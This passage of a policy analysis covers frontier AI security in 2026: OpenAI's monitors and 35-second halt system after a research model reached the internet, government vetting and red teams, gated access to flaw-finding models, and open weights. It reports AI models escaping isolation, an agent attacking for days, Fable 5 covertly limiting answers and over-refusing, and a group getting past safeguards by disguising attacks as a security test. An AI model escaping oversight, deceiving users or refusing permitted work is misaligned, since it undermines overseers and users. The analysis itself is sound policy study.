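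In August, OpenAI said it had paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It had also extended its monitoring to cover its more capable models whenever they used tools in evaluations or in that type of training. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. OpenAI aimed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of its system detecting a problem. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alarms was false, they were expected to pause the work. An agent could still be active for an hour, compared with about two and a half days in the July attack.

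The company estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, so monitoring $100 million worth of model use would cost about $20 million. A developer in a close race might be tempted to save that money by monitoring less.

OpenAI gave the fullest account on 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divides the safeguards into three stages: research, use by employees and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI says that during research it trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to escape so that it can find weaknesses. If a model does reach the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

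OpenAI also says that a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If Control Room fails, the most capable research models stop too, which is safer than letting them keep running. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that the stop function is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research team building its own. The 35 seconds start with the order, so the total delay also depends on how long the monitors take to notice a problem.

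Employees give models access to the internet, internal code and messages, so isolation offers less protection at that stage. OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on tests of whether the model behaves as intended, so it is important that the monitors work on the long, complicated tasks people actually give to agents. OpenAI's outside evaluators may be able to say more about that when they report.

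OpenAI has some evidence that the new arrangements work. In September its own monitors detected the research model that had reached the internet, whereas in July Hugging Face had to alert the company. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It also held back a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because more time was needed to meet its safety standards. OpenAI does not claim that its isolated environments cannot be breached.

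In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of the kind OpenAI had paused. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually become a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, as in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI. Even an imperfect document would give an inspector specific claims to test, such as the 35 seconds.

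OpenAI largely decides for itself which incidents to disclose. Employees can flag an incident for possible publication, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own leaders. The group may well choose openness, but it also knows about the company's lawsuits, customers and investors. The organisations that an agent breaks into need to know promptly, even if the group decides not to tell the public.

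## What can only governments do?

Only governments have the legal powers and secret information needed to tap a foreign spy's phone, arrest a thief or threaten another country with sanctions. Companies can vet staff and test their own defences, but a government can do both more thoroughly. By December 2026 the US government still had few regular ways of using these abilities to help AI developers, and its main civilian body for testing AI models had a small budget and no permanent director.

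### Finding the spies

Intelligence agencies can tell a developer whether a foreign state is trying to steal its models, how a particular group of hackers works, or which internet addresses to block today. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much technical detail, which companies can often get for themselves, and too few broad assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend. The study also reports complaints that government warnings are sometimes irrelevant and that companies must deal with too many agencies. These complaints may come from very few people, since all the study's interview citations on this subject carry the same date in March 2025, but earlier research on information sharing found similar problems.

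An intelligence agency often cannot pass on a secret report because the details would reveal its source. It can instead write a "tearline", a version without those details. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a phishing campaign, in which attackers send fake messages to steal passwords. The intelligence agencies write a tearline about the campaign, and a lead agency passes it to the developers. The developers search their systems and report back, even if they find nothing. The lead agency removes the companies' names, returns the results to the intelligence agencies and sends more details to any company that found signs of an attack.

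Mitch and colleagues recommended that the government choose a single agency for this job. They thought CISA or the National Security Agency (NSA) might suit it better than CAISI, though each has drawbacks. The government could also give some of the developers' employees security clearances to read the full reports. But those employees would have to read them in specially protected rooms, which newer developers may lack, and could not explain a warning to the uncleared engineers who had to act on it.

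More warnings do not always help, because a security team can read only a limited number. In a 2019 survey that Mitch and colleagues cite, at most 18 per cent of respondents named a government programme as their main source of information on threats. Developers should therefore start by telling the agencies what information they need from them.

Counterintelligence goes further than warnings, because it aims to uncover and disrupt foreign spying. A company that suspects an employee can search his work computer and dismiss him, but it has no power to find out who paid him. The FBI can ask a court for permission to monitor him. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government review where threats to AI developers rank on the list of priorities that guides US intelligence agencies. Even with a high ranking, investigators may want to keep watching a spy whom the company would want to remove immediately.

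### Checking staff

A developer can check references and criminal records, but it cannot search intelligence files for a job applicant's links to a foreign spy service. Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the government could help.

- It could give researchers in sensitive jobs full security clearances and keep checking them afterwards. This would exclude foreign citizens.
- It could investigate a person's background without granting a clearance, and leave the company to decide what to do about the findings. Foreign citizens might qualify, but the agency that does the checks would need new legal authority.
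- It could compare names with security databases and tell the company only whether each person passed.

The US government has experience with the simplest of these, the name check. Chemical plants used to send it the names of people who wanted access to their sites, and the checks identified at least ten with suspected links to terrorism. Spies are harder to find this way, because a competent intelligence service will try to recruit someone with a clean record. The checks also tend to miss employees who are careless or short of money.

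False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose five of a developer's 5,000 employees are foreign agents, and a check catches four of them but also flags 1 per cent of the innocent staff. It would flag about 54 people, 50 of them innocent. The numbers are invented, but real spies are probably rare enough for most alarms to be false. A failed check should therefore lead to further investigation or limits on access, and to dismissal only if the investigation supports it.

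Full clearances would also take time, because the agency responsible for them already had a large backlog in 2025. A developer could shorten the wait and keep more of its foreign researchers by vetting only the few people who can access the weights or change the security systems.

### Breaking in to test the defences

A red team is a group of friendly hackers who attack an organisation to find its weaknesses. Many developers already employ or hire red teams. Some government teams can also use classified intelligence to copy the methods of Chinese or Russian hackers, and they may have more time. According to Mitch and colleagues, a CISA team spent eight months on one civilian agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months, judging by the providers' websites. State attackers are patient, so a longer test gives a better idea of what they could do.

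The government offers these tests free to defence contractors and to operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Mitch and colleagues want to extend them to frontier developers, but the testing teams are short-staffed and the armed forces also need them. CISA lost some of its red-team staff in early 2025.

Developers may not want government help. They might worry about trade secrets and customers' data, or fear that a test will give officials a reason to regulate them. Mitch and colleagues propose starting with exercises in which the company's own security staff watch the government team at work and learn from it. These exercises would build trust, but they would not show whether the staff could detect an unexpected attack. A later, unannounced test would be more informative.

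### Tests with secret questions

To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, testers need to know how to make one. Governments classify much of this knowledge, and publishing good test questions could help an attacker. CSET therefore wants CAISI and the national laboratories to continue using classified data to test for chemical and biological risks, under a 2024 agreement between the Commerce and Energy Departments.

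The secrecy makes the results harder to use. If officials tell a developer only that its model is dangerous, its engineers may not know which answers to block, and they cannot check whether the questions were fair. A few employees with security clearances could review the details and design a fix, but they would have the same trouble explaining it to colleagues without clearances.

### Courts and diplomacy

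Only a government can prosecute a thief, as the Justice Department did with Linwei Ding. Prosecution works best against people the police can arrest. Foreign intelligence officers can avoid countries that would arrest them, and a public trial may reveal how investigators discovered the theft.

In June 2026, President Trump told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The laws he listed cover identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. They generally require a person to act knowingly or with intent, so they are a poor fit for a developer whose agents attack someone against the developer's wishes.

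Governments can also make agreements with the states that spy on them. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The following year, the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in break-ins by suspected Chinese groups, but it had begun before the agreement. American officials later accused China of breaking its promise. A similar promise about model weights would be even harder to check, because the victim might not notice the theft and China could call the weights a matter of national security rather than commerce.

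### Who does this work now?

The United States and Britain each have a public body that tests frontier models, and both rely on developers to cooperate. In May 2026, the American body, CAISI, signed testing agreements with three companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put fast innovation first. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that the details disappeared from the government's website within days and that officials did not explain why.

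CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). RAND assumes a state might spend as much on one routine operation to steal weights. CAISI does not have to defend the weights itself, but it competes for specialists with companies that can pay far more.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government appointed a director and dismissed him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became acting director. In August, members of Congress asked why CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on AI systems. By October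 CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The White House then moved to take closer control. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to report to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Supporters hope the change will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear political staff could soften its findings to please the industry. Regular publication would make any softening easier to detect, so the end of the public reports is more worrying than the new reporting line.

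The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023 to help defence contractors and other parts of the defence industry use AI securely. The centre shares intelligence on threats, tests networks and publishes advice, according to Mitch and colleagues. It is better placed than CAISI to help a developer resist a foreign state, but a developer without defence work may not qualify for all of its services. The NSA does not publish the centre's staff numbers or budget, so outsiders cannot judge how many companies it could help.

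### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the security agencies a larger role in testing models before release. It followed the discovery that Claude Mythos Preview could find large numbers of unknown software flaws. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a voluntary scheme with developers, in consultation with White House officials and NIST.

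The scheme applies to a "covered frontier model", which the order does not publicly define. The agencies must develop a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and decide what score makes a model "covered". The NSA's director decides whether each model is covered after consulting other officials. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the scheme should apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber abilities, as reported in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). A model that was good at biology but poor at hacking would presumably not be covered.

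A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The partners would use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important systems. For example, a developer that planned to give a group of banks access on 1 October could give officials access from 1 September. The public release might come much later.

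According to reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of the order would have made the review mandatory, and a later one allowed 90 days. Sacks welcomed the thirty-day period because developers could fit it into their usual preparations for release. Thirty days may be enough to run a prepared set of tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result and repair the model. The final order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence.

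Other measures in the order don't depend on developers volunteering their models. Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain better defensive tools. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would check reports of software flaws and decide which to repair first. That could prevent several companies from wasting time on the same flaw. But the order sets no standard for how developers protect their weights or contain their agents during testing.

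### What has happened since June?

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the scheme on time, but would not reveal its contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials discussed it with selected companies the next day and planned to show the details only to participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The scheme was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models the agencies have tested under it or whether any test has changed a company's plans.

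There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and the questions might help attackers. Secrecy about who can become a trusted partner or how a company can challenge a decision is harder to justify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The federation wants research centres that already work for the Pentagon to check the assessments, and NIST to publish the conditions for becoming a trusted partner.

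Those research centres take no money from the developers whose models they would assess, so they would be more independent than a tester that a company hires. But they depend on the Pentagon for work and may hesitate to contradict it. Publishing the partnership conditions seems the easier improvement, and it would let a hospital or a bank see why it had been left out.

The companies made separate promises in the accord they signed with Trump in September. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors of model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These auditors would not necessarily test whether a foreign spy could steal the models' weights.

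### How close should the partnership be?

CSET favours modest help that the government can mostly provide under existing law, such as sharing its experience of running secure buildings. It also wants defence research agencies to fund better ways of protecting models that millions of people use. That research might start with the gaps that Mitch and colleagues found when they compared 126 of RAND's recommended protections with five existing sets of guidance. Several protections lacked detailed standards, including limits on how fast data can leave a system. They suggest that NIST write the missing detailed standards and that the government help test chips that protect model weights. NIST usually works slowly because it consults widely, so it has begun a pilot project to publish early drafts of AI standards.

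This kind of partnership places little burden on developers, but it helps only those that want it. Mitch and colleagues think it would achieve little security compared with binding rules. It would most help a company that already takes state attackers seriously and lacks only the threat intelligence or skills to resist them.

Some proposals would also involve allied governments. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), by Philip Zelikow, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny, called for the United States to assess the worst threats from AI and prepare defences with its allies and private companies. Allies could share warnings and the cost of testing, on which Britain already spends more than the United States does. However, working with allies would mean that more people knew each secret. In August 2026 it was unclear whether allied governments could become trusted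 partners under the June order, as Axios noted.

A government could go further and run frontier development itself. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such a project could move the most sensitive work to a few guarded sites, vet everyone there and stop American developers from racing one another. It would also remove much of the externality problem, because the government would be responsible for harm to the public as well as the loss of the model.

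Nationalising the developers would not by itself produce more security engineers, and strict citizenship rules could drive away many of the researchers. The Manhattan Project was extremely secretive, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its bomb designs to the Soviet Union. A government that built the models would also have to judge the safety of its own work, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. It would control a technology that officials could use against political opponents, and fewer private companies would be able to refuse to help.

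A less drastic option would be for the government to build a few very secure data centres and rent them to developers. The developers would keep their staff and customers, while taxpayers would pay for the protections that no single developer has enough reason to buy. The government would need to treat competing tenants fairly and start building years before they needed the space.

### Can developers trust the government?

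The government has its own reasons for wanting software to remain insecure. Intelligence agencies break into foreign computers using flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, and a flaw loses its value once the maker fixes it. The US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose, but the NSA takes part in those decisions and gains from keeping some flaws secret.

One such decision involved a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had used for years, according to press reports. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, criminals used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted hospitals in England.

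Early access to powerful models makes this conflict more important. Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws, according to Tom's Hardware, and the NSA could use a model like it to look for more before the public or the software makers had access to it. The Federal Register text provides for limits on the government's use of the models it receives, but those limits are in the unpublished scheme. A public rule that agencies may use early access only for testing and defence would reassure developers, especially if an inspector outside the NSA could check the records.

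Political pressure is another risk. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware reports that the label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label, and the lawsuit was still unresolved in June. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that government influence over trusted partners could lead to "weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration".

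That dispute was about how the Pentagon could use Claude, and it does not show that officials would misuse a security test. But a developer that has seen the government punish a competitor may be less willing to reveal its weaknesses to a government red team. It would help to keep that team separate from the officials who award contracts, and to ban by law any use of the team's findings except for security.

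Governments also lose secrets. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. American officials suspected China. The files contained details of people's families, finances and foreign contacts, which a spy could use to choose whom to bribe or threaten. A vetting programme for AI researchers would create a similar set of records.

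The CIA lost many of its hacking tools in 2016 and apparently did not realise it until WikiLeaks began publishing them a year later. An internal review found that staff had shared administrators' passwords and that controls on removable storage were weak. It concluded that the CIA might never have known of the loss if the thief had quietly given the tools to a foreign state. A government agency could lose a developer's model weights in the same way, so agencies should avoid keeping copies of them. Testers can do much of their work through a connection to the developer's servers, and the June order requires only "access" to a model, which need not mean handing over the weights.

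## Who should get the most capable models first?

Whoever first gets a model that can find software flaws has an advantage, whether they want to repair the flaws or exploit them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave such models to vetted defenders before most other people, and largely decided for themselves who would get this early access. The defenders found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. In June the US government intervened, and customers around the world lost access to two models.

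### How gated access works

Gated access means offering a model only to vetted users. When the danger is hacking, it usually works like this:

1. The developer tests a new model and discovers that it can find software flaws and write code that exploits them.
2. The developer postpones the general release and lets vetted organisations use the model, normally on its own servers, where it can watch them and close their accounts.
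3. Those organisations scan important software. Experts check each suspected flaw and report the real ones to whoever maintains the software.
4. The maintainers write a fix, called a patch, and users install it.
5. The developer releases the model more widely once it has better safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations received Claude Mythos Preview at first. Anthropic also committed $100 million to help them, according to Just Security.

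The plan assumes that defenders can repair flaws before attackers get equally good tools. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The six-month mark passed at the beginning of December.

Suppose an expert confirms a serious flaw on 1 June. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch one, so the patch appears in mid-June. A company that waits three months to install it stays exposed until mid-September. That is still within six months, but the patch can show attackers where the flaw is, so the company may be in more danger in July than it was in May.

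Patching delays of three months are common. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports a survey by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, in which 45 per cent of IT service providers took longer than that to apply critical patches to critical systems. These providers run systems for other organisations, so late patches leave their customers exposed too.

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a patch exists. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, from the team that protects the EU's own institutions, cites a Google estimate that attackers exploit new flaws an average of seven days before the patch. That average can only include flaws that somebody exploited, so it doesn't show that attackers beat the patch every time. But organisations still need protections that work without a patch, such as multifactor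 authentication and good security logs.

### A narrow gate and a wider one

Anthropic chose its partners mainly by how much damage an attack on them could do. In June it invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

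OpenAI was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in April to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Users whom OpenAI trusts more can use more capable models. A related programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's main models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specialised models for more sensitive tasks.

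OpenAI argued against limiting these tools to a small group of approved partners. Its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said attackers can do real harm with mid-tier models, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*. If she is right, keeping the best models from most defenders puts those defenders at a disadvantage while attackers can still do harm. But each additional user might misuse the model or lose a password.

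Limiting a model to a short list of users does not guarantee security. The unauthorised users who reportedly got into Mythos in April also reached other Anthropic models, according to Just Security.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval to use Daybreak by September. OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it wanted defenders to use within six months. It gave priority to organisations with few security staff, such as water and electricity companies, local governments and small banks.

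The $1 billion is OpenAI's own figure, and much of it is OpenAI's own services, so the cost to the company depends on how it prices them. Six months may be enough to fix some old flaws, but a water company will still need protection afterwards, and may then have to choose between paying full price and giving up tools it has come to rely on.

### Flaws found, confirmed and fixed

Finding a flaw makes people safer only once someone repairs it. Most figures on these programmes come from the companies that run them. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity, but gave few details because attackers could use them. Anthropic published more about its scans of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

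Garrity (2026) published an outside check in September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, which compared Anthropic's claims with the company's public ledger of flaws. He writes for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. There are also figures from Trail of Bits, a security firm that works with OpenAI and volunteer maintainers under Daybreak (Techzine, *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet*).

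| Programme and date (2026) | Suspected flaws | Confirmed as real | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scans, May, serious flaws only | 6,202 | 1,587 of the 1,752 checked | 75 |
| Anthropic's findings, September, all flaws | 26,153 | Anthropic claims a rate of 91.4% | 202 in its ledger, 421 on its dashboard |
| Trail of Bits, August, all flaws | 2,036 | 1,357 | 466 |

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes in May. Many of its reports were recent, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and many maintainers had too much work. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Poor reports written by AI had already been wasting maintainers' time. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Infosecurity Magazine that since the spring maintainers had also faced a flood of genuine reports.

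The backlog was still large in September. By Garrity's count, less than 10 per cent of Anthropic's findings had reached a maintainer after five months, a rate of roughly 500 a month. At that rate, the rest would take almost four years to reach maintainers. Many of them are minor or mistaken, and Anthropic can deal with the most serious first, but four years is far longer than the lead it expected defenders to have.

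Garrity also doubts that so many of the findings are real, because Anthropic's ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate reports than fixed flaws. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because withdrawn and duplicate reports made up only 9 per cent of the ledger, which would fit Anthropic's claimed rate, and most of the other reports were still open.

His evidence on severity is better. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent serious, while the maintainers called only 51.3 per cent serious. The experts who checked Anthropic's results in May also found many flaws less serious than Claude had estimated. Anthropic's unchecked counts of serious flaws are therefore probably much too high.

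In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep a flaw secret until users have had time to install the patch. That reason does not apply to totals, and Anthropic's dashboard shows more than twice as many fixes as its ledger.

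Maintainers had accepted fixes for about 23 per cent of the flaws that Trail of Bits reported, compared with 8 per cent of those that Anthropic reported, according to its ledger. One likely reason is that Trail of Bits also writes patches, which leaves maintainers less to do. Companies that repair their own code can move faster still. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, according to Anthropic.

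Public agencies have tried the models too. In November, ENISA and CERT-EU described using several frontier models to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them, according to OpenAI, which supplied some of the models and has an interest in a good result. The figure supports the companies' claim that most carefully checked findings are real, but it does not show how many of the flaws anyone repaired, or how many false alarms the agencies discarded before asking the maintainers.

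ENISA has also used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes. The most serious was in a program for tracking security flaws. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* explains that an attacker could have reused an old account recovery link to reset someone's password.

### Who has to wait?

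A small town's water company is unlikely to qualify for a programme for organisations whose failure could affect 100 million people. It may still benefit when its software suppliers use the model to fix their products. But someone at the company has to install the patches, and some of its equipment may be too old to receive any.

Many hospitals, schools and water companies could not run these models themselves even if they had access. OpenAI therefore wants to reach them through intermediaries such as managed security providers, which look after other organisations' security. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* points out that this makes the intermediaries responsible for more of the oversight. In ENISA's survey, 43 per cent of IT service providers had not carried out any security assessments in a year. A provider with access to a powerful model and to hundreds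 of customers' systems would be an attractive target, so it should have to meet stricter conditions than a company that only scans its own code.

Money and training may help small organisations more than early access to the best model. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with technical help. It says state and utility staff could check and repair systems while the water kept running. It has also started a pilot to train public-sector defenders with MS-ISAC, which shares security information among American state and local governments.

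Independent researchers often find flaws that nobody has hired them to look for, and they can test the companies' claims. OpenAI accepts verified individuals. Anthropic lets approved security professionals use its public models with fewer restrictions, and said in June that it wanted to offer many more organisations abilities like those of Mythos. OpenUK, a British open-source organisation, objects that companies are restricting some fixes as well as the models, through subscriptions or memberships. If only paying customers receive a fix, everyone else who uses the software could remain exposed.

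### The June 2026 restriction

In June 2026 Anthropic's newest models were Fable 5, which was widely available, and the more specialised Mythos 5. People had criticised Fable 5 for refusing questions about cybersecurity and passing them to weaker models. On 11 June Anthropic apologised because Fable 5 had also secretly limited its answers to users the company suspected of trying to copy its technology, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*.

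On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The paper also reports that some businesses had to stop in the middle of a task, even if they had bought access through a large cloud company.

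Homeland Security News Wire, which dates the restriction a day later, says it was reportedly imposed because unauthorised people had used restricted models and users could sometimes get around the safeguards in public ones.

On 26 June the department allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Foreign customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

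The department had published no criteria for its decision and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Homeland Security News Wire argued that the restriction wasted a brief chance to strengthen American networks, and that as many defenders as possible should have these tools even if some attackers get them too. That argument is convincing for models that mostly help people find and repair flaws in their own code, but much less so for a model that can write working attacks, because an attacker may need only one flaw while defenders are still working through thousands.

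If people could bypass the safeguards, the government had good reason to act quickly. But the order applied by nationality, which is a poor guide to who is dangerous. It covered the security team of an allied country's bank but not an American criminal. The government could have dealt with the problem more directly by asking Anthropic to suspend the risky functions until it had repaired the safeguards.

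### What can other countries rely on?

The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, but it showed other governments that they could lose a frontier model without warning and have no remedy under their contracts. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI, according to a draft article by Woodward and Rogoyski that has not been peer reviewed. Almost every other country depends on companies in one of the two.

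Losing access would hurt defenders more than determined attackers. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, after disguising the work as a security test. The group used commercial access, and restrictions based on nationality are hard to enforce on individual accounts. A country might therefore lose the best tools for defence while its enemies kept using similar ones against it.

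ENISA has already had to wait. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reported its access to Mythos at the beginning of June, shortly before the American restriction. But ENISA didn't receive Mythos 5 until September, after months of trying, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to frontier AI with access to satellite navigation. The United States used to deliberately make the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. Few countries could build their own frontier models, because a single training run may cost more than $1 billion by 2027 and the price keeps rising.

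A cheaper option is for a country to run existing models in its own data centres, including open-weight models as a fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars. These models would probably be less capable than the best American ones, but they could still review code, sort security alerts and help decide which patches to install first. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend negotiating guarantees of access and continuing to spend on basic security. Most successful break-ins still depend on basic failings, so for now unpatched servers put most countries at greater risk than losing access to a frontier model would.

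### What the companies ask of everyone else

In late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter on cyber defence, as Crellin (2026) reported in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, contains requests to four groups.

- Every organisation should treat security as an urgent priority for its leaders, repair its most dangerous weaknesses first and demand better security in what it buys.
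- Security companies should keep testing defences against frontier models and give critical infrastructure operators practical help.
- Governments should pay for security at essential services that cannot afford it, share intelligence, speed up the expansion of trusted access and impose costs on attackers.
- AI companies should provide access to models, "significant funding" and training, and make it possible to trace who is responsible for an AI agent.

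The signatories want governments and AI companies to share the cost and every organisation to do its own repairs. These requests are sensible, but the letter contains no amounts or deadlines and names nobody to check that the signatories do their part. Many signatories sell AI or security services, so they would gain from some of the spending they recommend. They also ask for trusted access to expand more quickly, but do not specify who should decide which organisations get it.

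### Who should choose?

A developer is well placed to check users and close accounts. It is less suited to deciding whose safety comes first, because it has commercial reasons to favour large customers and may not want to help a rival. Governments know more about which services a country depends on, but they may favour political allies or keep a model for their own spies.

The American government already has some say in who gets the most capable models first. Under the June executive order, developers and officials jointly choose the trusted partners for some models. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

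In July the European Commission announced that it would work with ENISA on a "European blueprint" for how public and private organisations get access to advanced AI for cybersecurity, according to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse*. It also plans a European capacity to evaluate such models, which it expects to have in 2027. Clear conditions for access would help European hospitals and power companies apply, but those conditions could not make an American developer supply a model that the US government has told it to withhold.

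The best arrangement would probably divide the job. A public body could publish the criteria, the developer could apply them and watch for misuse, and someone independent of both could hear appeals from organisations the developer turned down. The criteria should cover how many people depend on an organisation, how well it would guard its access and whether it can fix the flaws it finds. On the evidence so far, the ability to fix flaws deserves more weight than it has received. Companies that maintain widely used software would then be near the front of the queue, as would volunteer maintainers if somebody pays for the extra help they need.

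Taking access away also needs rules. A developer should be able to close an account at once if it suspects misuse. A government that wants to cut off whole countries should have to give its reasons and set a date for reviewing the decision. Except in an emergency, it should also have to warn the hospitals and power companies that use the model to defend themselves.

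## Does strong security require closed models?

A developer can choose who uses its model only while it controls every copy, which means keeping the weights private. But a closed model is not always safer for the people who depend on it, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The security case for keeping models closed is therefore strong for a few dangerous abilities but weak as a general rule.

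### What publication changes

RAND's security levels stop mattering for a model once its weights are public. The developer still has to guard the weights until release day, because a thief could otherwise use the model before anyone had tested it. After release, someone could add a hidden flaw to a popular model and upload the altered copy under a similar name. A developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the original file, which an altered copy won't match, but this helps only users who check it.

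Most safeguards, such as monitoring, filters and account bans, depend on the developer's servers. An open-weight model has only the safeguards that training put into it, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can often remove that tendency with a little more training. Such retraining was rarely necessary in the tests behind UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got round the refusals by asking again.

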